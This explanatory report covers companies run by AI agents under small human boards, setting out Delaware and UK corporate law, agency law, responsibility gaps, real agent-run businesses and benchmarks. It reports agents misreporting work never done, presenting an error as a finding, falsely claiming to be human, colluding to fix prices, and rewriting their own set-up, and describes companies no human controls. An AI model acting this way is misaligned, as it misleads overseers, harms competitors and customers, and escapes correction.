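# AI-run companies with small human boards: who decides, who supervises and who is responsible

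## An AI-run company, its human board and the law it starts from

An AI-run company is one in which AI agents make and carry out the daily operating decisions. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending orders or payments, without a person approving each step. The agents do the work of buyers, sales staff and managers. The company's board is made up of directors, who hold the legal power to manage the corporation or direct its management. Agents cannot be directors in the US state of Delaware, because its *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human.

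The example throughout is an invented Delaware corporation that sells laboratory supplies wholesale and has no employees. Its three human directors each spend 8 hours a week on it. Its AI agents take 4,000 logged actions a day, five days a week, such as price queries, messages to suppliers and payments. The company has assets of $2.5 million, liabilities of $0.5 million and $1 million of liability insurance, which pays people the company has harmed.

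In one order, a university chemistry department asks the company for 400 boxes of acid-resistant gloves. The company has none in stock, so an agent collects quotes, picks a supplier the company has never used, and negotiates the price by email from $10 a box to $9. It pays the supplier $3,600, books a carrier to take the gloves straight to the university, and sends an invoice for $4,400. This takes less than an hour and adds a few dozen lines to the log. No director sees any of it, because the order looks like every other order that day.

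### What a corporation is

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The Delaware Code lists these powers. If the glove purchase is valid, the corporation is the buyer, and neither the directors nor the agent owns the gloves or owes the price.

Delaware's rules matter well beyond the state because 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had their legal home there in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

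Shareholders own the corporation. They put in money in exchange for shares and elect the directors, and in Delaware the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without a reason. The directors normally act by majority vote, so two of the three can carry a decision. Officers, such as a president or a secretary, run the business, and the bylaws or the board set their titles and duties. A company without employees still needs officers, if only to sign documents and keep the minutes, but one person may hold several offices, and a director may also be an officer.

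The Delaware Code requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let the directors of a large company appoint people to run daily operations and supervise them. The same wording seems to let a board hand those operations to software, though the statute does not specify how much direction is enough. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty however much work they delegate.

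Limited liability means that owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts themselves. Suppose a court ordered the invented company to pay $5 million. Its net assets are $2 million, and its insurer might pay another $1 million if the policy covered the loss. That would leave roughly $2 million unpaid, which the shareholders would not owe. However, shareholders are still liable under the Delaware Code for debts that arise from their own conduct, and limited liability does not protect a director who personally does wrong.

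### Legal agents and AI agents

A corporation can act only through others. A legal agent is a person or body authorised to act for another, called the principal, so that its acts bind the principal. The standard American summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), requires that both sides agree to the relationship and that the legal agent act under the principal's control. A human buyer working for the invented company would be its legal agent. If she agreed, within her authority, to pay $9 a box, the company would owe that price.

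An agent's authority usually extends beyond its explicit instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. with orders to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Nobody had mentioned couriers, but the assistant had authority to hire this one because the job was urgent and the assistant could reasonably believe that the employer would accept the cost. The agent that chose an unfamiliar glove supplier was likewise filling a gap in its instructions.

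The AI running the company is not a legal agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Restatement's commentary, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and rules them out as principals or legal agents. The commentary qualifies this with "at present", and Powell would like the law to change. Desai and Riedl explain that it has not changed because software cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred by the threat of lost pay, damages or prosecution, which usually keeps human representatives in line. For legal purposes, the AI is something the company owns or, often, a service it rents under a provider's terms.

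No AI system yet has legal personhood, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) argues for granting AI systems a limited form of it, but accepts that the law now treats them almost without exception as tools. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by senior lawyers published in July 2026, starts from the same premise. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the reasoning, an AI system cannot itself be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among others.

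In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Blycha and colleagues report that the tribunal called the argument remarkable and rejected it. The decision comes from a small-claims body and binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave out information rather than negotiating a deal and paying for it.

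Calling the agent a tool makes it pointless for the supplier to sue the software, but it leaves open whether the company agreed to a price that no human there knew about. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, told prospective investors in November 2026 that it is unclear whether, and when, an AI agent's actions bind the business that deploys it. Warnings in share offerings lean towards caution, so this is weak evidence of how a court would rule, but it does show that a leading developer of agents considers the question unsettled.

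### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Suppose the gloves were the wrong grade. Acid soaks through a pair and burns a student's hand. The student's family asks who is responsible, which could mean several things.

Philosophers have long distinguished different meanings of "responsibility". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame for a wrong, the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens, and the duty to prevent harm. For a company, it is more practical to sort responsibility by what people want after something has gone wrong.

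They may want to know who made the decision. The agent chose the supplier, but the directors had earlier decided to let agents choose suppliers without asking.

People may want to know who must explain an AI agent's decision. The log can show what the agent did, and the agent can generate a reason for its choice, but only a legal person can have a duty to answer to a court or to the shareholders. In practice, that person is the corporation, which speaks through its directors and officers.

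The first candidates to pay for it are the corporation and its insurer, and perhaps the glove supplier or the firm that provided the agent. The shareholders normally don't have to pay with their own money.

A court can fine a corporation, but as a rule it can punish a director only for something the director did or failed to do. It cannot usefully punish the AI agent, which has no liberty to lose and no money of its own.

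The answers can differ, and in the glove case they probably do: software decided, the directors explain, the company and its insurer pay, and perhaps no human deserves punishment. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another. Insurance that covered every claim, for example, would not help a director explain an order she never saw. The four questions therefore need separate answers at every stage, from choosing a legal form to shutting the agents down.

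### Three arrangements

People use the phrase "AI company" for quite different things, and the four answers shift with the arrangement.

In the simplest case, people run the business and use AI tools. Desai and Riedl point to a founder, profiled in the *New York Times* in April 2026, who built a $1.8 billion company with his brother. AI tools helped him set up the sales site, generate advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. Responsibility is fairly clear here because one person visibly made the decisions, checked the software and made good its mistakes.

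In the second arrangement, which the invented company uses, agents run operations under a human board. Nobody approves the glove order, but the three board members have the legal power to forbid such orders, change the agents' instructions or switch the agents off.

The third has no human managers. A draft Delaware bill, due to come before the legislature in January 2027, would create a company of this kind, with an AI agent as manager and no directors. According to Fasken, critics object that fines are only part of what keeps businesses honest, because people also have consciences and fear for their jobs, reputations and liberty.

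The borders are not sharp in practice. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a hypothetical case near the first border, in which a founder engages a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff, and the agents report back to him. If he reads the reports and makes the decisions, he is using the agents as tools, but if he only skims the reports, the agents are running the company. Similarly, three directors who never open the log still hold all their legal powers, but day to day their company has no human managers.

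### The responsibility gap

An older worry is that nobody can be held responsible for some harms done by machines. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) set out this worry for machines that learn.

The argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so the operator who switches it on accepts the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this,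 because the lift had changed its own settings in use. If nobody had enough control, nobody can fairly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

The glove order fits the pattern, because the directors did not pick the supplier and the model's developer could hardly have foreseen the choice. Today's agents, however, can surprise their owners without learning on the job. Blycha and colleagues say agents are unpredictable because a statistical model generates each plan afresh instead of following a fixed path.

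One reply is that a company already fills much of this gap. Large companies have always done things that no single person in them decided. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's organisation chart and rules for deciding form an internal decision structure, which turns the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out this view. The company is also a legal person with its own money, so an injured person can sue it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The company can still be liable to pay even if no director controlled the order.

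*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) takes a related reply from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. On this view, AI systems act in partnership with the people who design and supervise them, and those people share in what the systems do. In the invented company, the directors gave the agents their task and can take it away.

Both replies are weaker on blame. French's structure combines the acts of people, each of whom the company could question or dismiss. In an AI-run company, almost all the acts it combines come from software. Companies also had trouble with blame long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a wrong that each has a fair excuse. This problem may have no neat solution. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, for one class of group decisions,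 a procedure that leaves no gap in responsibility and does not fragment it must let a single member decide everything. A board of three directors voting by majority gives no member that power.

The gap is widest in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because the agent has neither legal personhood nor intent and its developer could not predict what it would do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that gaps in blame can lead people to look for a scapegoat. In a company with only three humans, those three are easy to single out.

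Finally, a company can fill the gap only if it has money and people behind it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep operating after their owner dies, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. The invented company is better placed, with $2 million in net assets, a $1 million insurance policy and three directors who each work 8 hours a week.

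## What agents have managed when given a business to run

Since 2025 an AI developer, two start-ups and a journalist have let AI agents run real businesses. Agents have learned to sell snacks at a profit, and one small software business more than doubled its monthly revenue under them, but a shop and a café with human staff spent more than they earned. People still did important work in these trials, such as signing leases and employing staff. No documented business appears to match the invented company, in which agents run everything under a part-time board of three.

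### Vending machines

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the store with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real tools and money. The agent, named Claudius, lost money and sold tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it once told people it was a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

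By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests on the messaging service Slack. The agents could not restock the machines themselves, but according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), they could ask the company's staff to do it or to help with an order, for a fee.

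Project Vend did better in its second phase. Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and more tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It changed the models and tools together and kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so it is unclear which change helped. The store also did not have to find customers, because it served people in the office where it stood.

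People could still manipulate Claudius, and it still ran into legal trouble, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. At another machine that Andon Labs had equipped, *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the agent to give away the entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

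### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique selling snacks, candles and books, on April 10, 2026. The shop had staff to manage and rent to pay, whereas a vending machine has no staff and little or no rent. The start-up signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors to fit out the shop, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. It also chose the stock and prices and drew up the staff rota.

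Luna made several mistakes that would have been obvious to anyone standing in the shop. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. Errors in the rota closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based partly on *New York Times* reporting.

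The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg covered it, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian summary, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone comes to about $250 a day. In September the local news site SFGATE visited and found the shop without customers and losing money fast.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April and put an agent named Mona in charge. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, found the coffee beans, set the prices, hired the staff, managed the accounts and applied for food permits, according to Business Today (2026). In its first week of buying stock, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered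 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes these episodes from Andon Labs' account. The baristas displayed Mona's odd purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

PYMNTS covered the café's first two weeks in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but the figures were weaker than that title suggests. The café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had used up much of a starting budget of more than $21,000, the news agency UNB reported. Much of the money went on setting up, so these figures are little guide to whether the café could pay its way in the long run.

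Luna makes most of the shop's daily decisions, but Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff and owes their wages and the rent. The lease commits the start-up to $270,000 over three years, far more than Luna's whole budget. Andon Labs' own people also deal with personnel matters, such as paying an assistant whose shift Luna has cancelled. Co-founder Lukas Petersson therefore overstated the agents' independence when he told Fortune (2026) in June that they were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker.

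### A start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a technology start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents as his co-founders and employees. He told Scientific American that he was the only human at the company. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), he set it up to find out what agents could and could not do, and recorded the results in his podcast *Shell Game*.

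The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done. Each agent's memory was a growing log, so an agent could later treat an invented report in its log as fact. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ratliff discussed this and a more basic problem: the agents did nothing until something triggered them, and then kept messaging one another unless they had a condition that told them when to stop. In *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, Tangermann quotes a remark that they had "basically talked themselves to death". The agents also failed to supervise the work of a human intern at HurumoAI.

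The company launched and was then looking for new ways to raise money. Ratliff covered the launch in Shell Game's *Episode 8* (January 2026).

Invented progress is a worse problem for a board than the 120 eggs, because directors who give 8 hours a week depend on what the agents report. They can't tell a false report from a true one until someone checks the work behind it.

### Skyfall AI's three businesses

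Skyfall AI, a start-up based in San Francisco and Toronto, buys businesses that already have customers. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small company and install an AI chief executive, as BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) describes. Skyfall aimed to double the company's revenue within six months.

By November 9, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put them under Steve, a network of agents. Monthly revenue at one had risen by 127.7%, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Revenue at the second was still 3% below its level at purchase, although Skyfall AI says it had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. Steve had been running the third for only a week.

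The first of these is the best commercial result so far, but it comes from a company promoting its own product. Skyfall AI's announcement does not name the businesses or give a profit figure. It also gives no revenue in dollars, and revenue is much easier to double from a very low starting point. The growth figure covers the last quarter, but Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before it took over. Skyfall also had 25 researchers when it announced its plans in July, far more technical help than a small business normally has.

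Skyfall's system has the clearest rules of all these trials on what the agents may decide and what they must leave to a person. Before an action goes ahead, software called a policy engine checks the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers against a list of rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, let Steve refund up to $30 automatically and require approval for anything larger. A board could use the same method to keep certain decisions for itself.

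Steve also rewrites parts of its own code and instructions. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same job back and forth, partly because one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own set-up so that a coordinating agent settles such cases. The repair was sensible, but it means the system now running the business differs slightly from the one the owner first approved.

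Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. Its investor NextView Ventures expects people to keep handling the legal paperwork, initial set-up and taxes. The human owner is the closest equivalent in these trials to the invented company's board, but an owner that built the software knows much more about it than three part-time directors would.

### Simulated businesses

The real trials are few and all different, so models are easier to compare in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Otherwise,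 its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored about $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. By September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's score.

A simulated year in the benchmark takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The invented company's agents take 4,000 actions a day, so they would do roughly a simulated year's work every day. Several agents would share that work, but a good benchmark score is still weak evidence that they would stay on course for months.

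Andon Labs also runs a version of its simulation in which rival models have vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, Futurism reported. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three later models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, began coordinating prices once they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price fixing between real competitors is illegal in the United States, so a board that looked only at profits could miss a serious offence.

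### Work to an employee's standard

Running a company also takes analysis, planning and judgement, which operating a vending machine hardly tests. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

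In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count a score of 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent running a wholesaler could make a similar mistake by setting a price too high and then reporting that demand had collapsed.

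Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any company that plans to have agents check other agents.

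Agents can already do some simple tasks acceptably. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Agents doing freelance work have also improved quickly but still fail often. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a professional on 16.1% of them, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the researchers tried AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high.

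Many of these projects are harder than a wholesaler's daily routine. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is probably closer to that routine. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on it and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### Old failures and persistent ones

Early agents tended to become erratic over long periods. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by inventing a cybercrime and emailing the FBI about it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The best models now perform steadily through the whole simulated year.

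Models have also become much better at starting a business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes how, in November 2026, he asked Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are funding. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. HurumoAI's agents needed far more prodding. The launch doesn't show whether the business will reach its sales target.

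Agents still make false reports, but the reports have become less crude. HurumoAI's agents described work that had never happened, whereas GPT-6 Astra did the work but mistook its own error for a discovery. An error like Astra's is harder for a director to catch because the log contains a real experiment with real results.

It is less clear how well newer models resist manipulation. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters and Anthropic's employees dealt with models that are now about a year old or more. They were also playing with a snack machine, and a wholesaler's customers have a more serious reason to push for discounts.

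Agents also still buy things that make no sense for the place where they will be used. At the café this did little harm, because the baristas noticed the eggs and pointed out the problem. The invented company's gloves go straight from the supplier to the university, with no staff to check them, so the first person to notice that they are the wrong grade may be a student handling acid.

### Judging a particular business

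The evidence favours agents most where the work happens on a computer, customers come back regularly, each mistake is small and someone notices it quickly. Much of the invented company's business fits this description. Its agents collect quotes, negotiate by email and send invoices, and models have become good at similar work in Vending-Bench 2. The company can reasonably leave its agents to reorder the same gloves from the same supplier.

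An order from a new supplier is riskier, because the agent must judge a product it cannot examine. A mistake could also cost the invented company far more than any Andon Labs has reported, since the company has $2.5 million in assets and Luna had only $100,000 to spend. Directors could begin with repeat orders and a low spending limit, and raise the limit as results come in. For new suppliers, they could pay an outside laboratory to test a sample before the first delivery goes to a customer.

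## Choosing a legal form under existing law

AI agents can run a wholesaler, but they cannot own it. A legal person has to hold its stock and owe its debts, and the legal form the founder chooses determines how many humans the business needs. A Delaware corporation normally needs at least one human director. A limited liability company (LLC) gives its founder much more freedom, and some legal scholars think an LLC could operate with no humans at all, though courts have not yet tested this.

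### Human directors

The invented company has three directors by choice, since the Delaware Code requires only one. There may also be a way around the rule that directors must be human. Under the Code, a board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) takes these words to mean that a founder can do without a board. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gives it no board and makes BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing.

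An accepted filing is much weaker evidence than a court ruling, and this one did not put software in charge. When a certificate removes the board, the Code gives the board's powers and duties to the "person or persons" the certificate names. Software is not a legal person, so LoPucki had to put an LLC in the board's place. Whether any human controls the corporation then depends on who controls the LLC.

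The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, lets shareholders agree to abolish the board, but whoever takes over the directors' powers also takes over their liability.

In the UK, a private company needs at least one director and a public company at least two, and at least one director must be human. The others may be companies, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with a few exceptions. *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a guide by the law firm Burness Paull, says the ban is not yet in force, but the guide is undated, so a founder who wants a corporate director would need to check the current position. An AI system cannot be a director either way, because it is neither a human nor a company.

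Germany is stricter and requires every managing director of a GmbH, the usual German private company, to be a natural person with full legal capacity. LoPucki also quotes a provision on shareholders who, deliberately or through gross negligence, let someone who is barred from the post run the company. They must compensate the company for damage that person causes by breaching a manager's duties. The provision refers to a "person", so it is unclear whether it covers shareholders who hand the business to software. A founder who left a GmbH entirely to AI agents would therefore risk personal liability.

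### Can an AI be an officer?

Delaware's rules on officers don't say that an officer must be human. On a quick reading, a board could name its lead agent president.

An AI could not sign a loan agreement as president, because the president signs as the company's legal agent and, as Powell notes, only a person can be a legal agent. A bank that wanted the president's signature on the loan would have good reason to ask which human had authorised it. The simple solution is for one of the three directors to serve as both president and secretary, while the AI agents draft the documents.

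Some companies have announced AI appointments. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists VITAL and Aiden Insight. A Hong Kong investment firm said in 2014 that VITAL had joined its board, and Aiden Insight is a non-voting board observer at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company. Such appointments are largely symbolic because the humans on the board keep the legal power to decide.

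### The limited liability company

An LLC is a legal person with limited liability, like a corporation. Its owners, called members, run it under a private contract known as the operating agreement. They can manage the business themselves or appoint managers, and a member can be another company. Most LLC statutes do not require an annual meeting. Delaware's statute leaves more to the founders than most other statutes do, and its stated policy is to give "the maximum effect" to freedom of contract.

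The invented company could have been an ordinary LLC. Its three humans would be managers instead of directors, and the operating agreement would list the decisions reserved for them and leave the rest to the agents. The main difference from a corporation is that only the founders' agreement would require human managers, and a later amendment could remove them.

### An LLC with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has taken this freedom to its limit. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC without members could give software a legal existence of sorts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

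1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does what a particular software system decides, within any limits the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers the system's equipment, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

If the founder of a laboratory supplier did this, the software would still have no rights of its own. The LLC would own the gloves and owe payment for them, and under the operating agreement the software's choice of supplier would count as the LLC's. The software would not have to be very capable, but someone would have to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores a claim can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to do this.

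The first and third steps are ordinary business practice. The second relies on a contract that defers to an algorithm, and the scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that such contracts may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

The main dispute is over the fourth step. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC cannot outlast its members. According to Bayern, Scherer relies partly on New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd, because legislators never meant to let software run companies on its own.

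Bayern answers that a definition does not determine when a company ends. New York covers that in a separate section, which lets an LLC survive for a time without members in some circumstances. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding new ones after the last member leaves. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state laws, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even if the LLC did dissolve, it would continue to exist while someone settled its affairs, which can take years.

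Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. The time limits support his case less, because legislators had an ordinary reason to allow temporary gaps in ownership. Lawyers create "shelf" companies to sell later, and a sole owner may die before an heir takes over. Allowing a company to go without an owner temporarily is quite different from allowing it to do so forever. Delaware also has its own LLC statute, so a reading of the uniform act or of Virginia's law would not settle the question for Delaware.

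Bayern also doubts that a court would want to intervene. A robot's LLC might buy a house for $350,000, and the neighbours might find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If a court then declared the LLC invalid, it would be hard to say who should get the house or what wrong the neighbours had suffered. This argument is persuasive when nobody has been hurt, but a student with an acid burn would give a court a much stronger reason to look for a human behind the company.

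A founder worried about the fourth step could keep some members but take away their power. Two LLCs could become each other's only member before the founder leaves both. Four sympathetic people could remain members under an agreement that requires all four to agree before anyone interferes with the software. In Bayern's most extreme version, an LLC pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small fee to become members, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 to vote against everything. Only one state would have to accept such a scheme, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

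These variants show that a company can have many human members on paper and no human control, which matters even to a founder who would never use them. A company whose three directors could not change the agents' instructions would be in much the same position.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki largely agrees with Bayern about what the law allows, but wants to stop it. LoPucki calls a company that no human controls an "algorithmic entity". Such a company could be more ruthless than one with a human in charge, because software may feel no sympathy for the people it harms. It would be harder to deter, because the state cannot imprison it and it has no friends or colleagues to disapprove. It would also be easy to copy. When LoPucki wrote, some places registered companies within an hour, and some charged as little as $70.

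Bayern answers that software can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing human. LoPucki considers the human's involvement decisive, because there are some things almost anyone would refuse to do, and the police can arrest a person who does them.

LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest is an advantage. A founder might also use one to avoid blame, by setting the software a general goal such as making money and then giving up control. If the software later organised a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. LoPucki doubts that any single government could prevent this, because companies can move to another jurisdiction and US states compete to register them.

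The states also know little about who controls the companies they register. Brensing notes that the US and the EU have since adopted rules requiring companies to disclose their ultimate owners, which partly address this problem. However, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the US rules in March 2025. Brensing found no jurisdiction with a law aimed specifically at algorithmic entities.

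LoPucki wrote before capable agents existed, so much of the warning is a prediction. Andon Labs' simulated vending market gives it some support, because agents there fixed prices although nobody had told them to break the law. A memberless company would also leave injured people worse off. The student's family, for example, could sue the LLC, but it would have no owner or director to explain why the gloves were the wrong grade.

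### Should the law allow AI directors?

Some scholars want AI systems to sit on boards. Romanova argues that companies with good AI management will outperform their rivals and can then afford even better management, and that regions short of skilled managers could use AI management to catch up. Romanova credits several legal scholars with showing that AI systems could manage companies, including Martin Petrin and LoPucki, though LoPucki meant it as a warning. Romanova found no country with legislation on such systems and proposes separate rules for them because the existing ones are written for human managers.

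The main objection to an AI director is that directors have to answer for their decisions as well as make good ones, and an AI would have nothing of its own to lose. On a board with two humans, it could still cast the deciding vote whenever they disagreed.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the threat of damages should make a capable AI agent take care to avoid harm, even though nobody can imprison it. The agent needs money and computing power for whatever it is trying to achieve, and it would have less of both if its company had to pay damages. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each official act would carry a digital certificate that traces it to the company and so to its owners. The company would be the legal person, and the paper leaves open whether the AI itself should ever be one.

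This proposal could work for agents that pursue stable goals and protect the company's money to achieve them. It is a poor fit for the agent that gave away its entire stock to reporters. Newer models can run a simulated vending business steadily for a year, but we can infer little from that about whether the threat of damages would restrain them. Even under this proposal, the law would require identifiable human owners.

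The dispute makes little practical difference to a founder today, because a board can ask an AI system to prepare its papers, criticise its plans and attend its meetings without giving it a vote.

A company can satisfy the human-director rule without getting any human judgement. LoPucki describes a large trade in "nominee" directors, who agree to follow instructions even though the law requires them to act in what they believe are the company's best interests. A director who approved everything the AI agents proposed would still meet the Delaware Code's requirement that directors be natural persons. Her liability for doing so would depend on the law of directors' duties.

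### A human company above an AI-run one

Brensing proposes a structure with two companies. A human controls a holding company, which owns an operating company and acts as its director. The holding company can veto the operating company's decisions or shut it down. The operating company makes contracts, holds assets and provides services, and an AI system directs its daily work.

The operating company's articles of association, its basic rules, would limit what it may do. Brensing's version bans weapons work and requires quarterly public reports and a yearly outside audit. It also commits half of net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. A commercial founder could drop the profit rule and keep the reports and audits.

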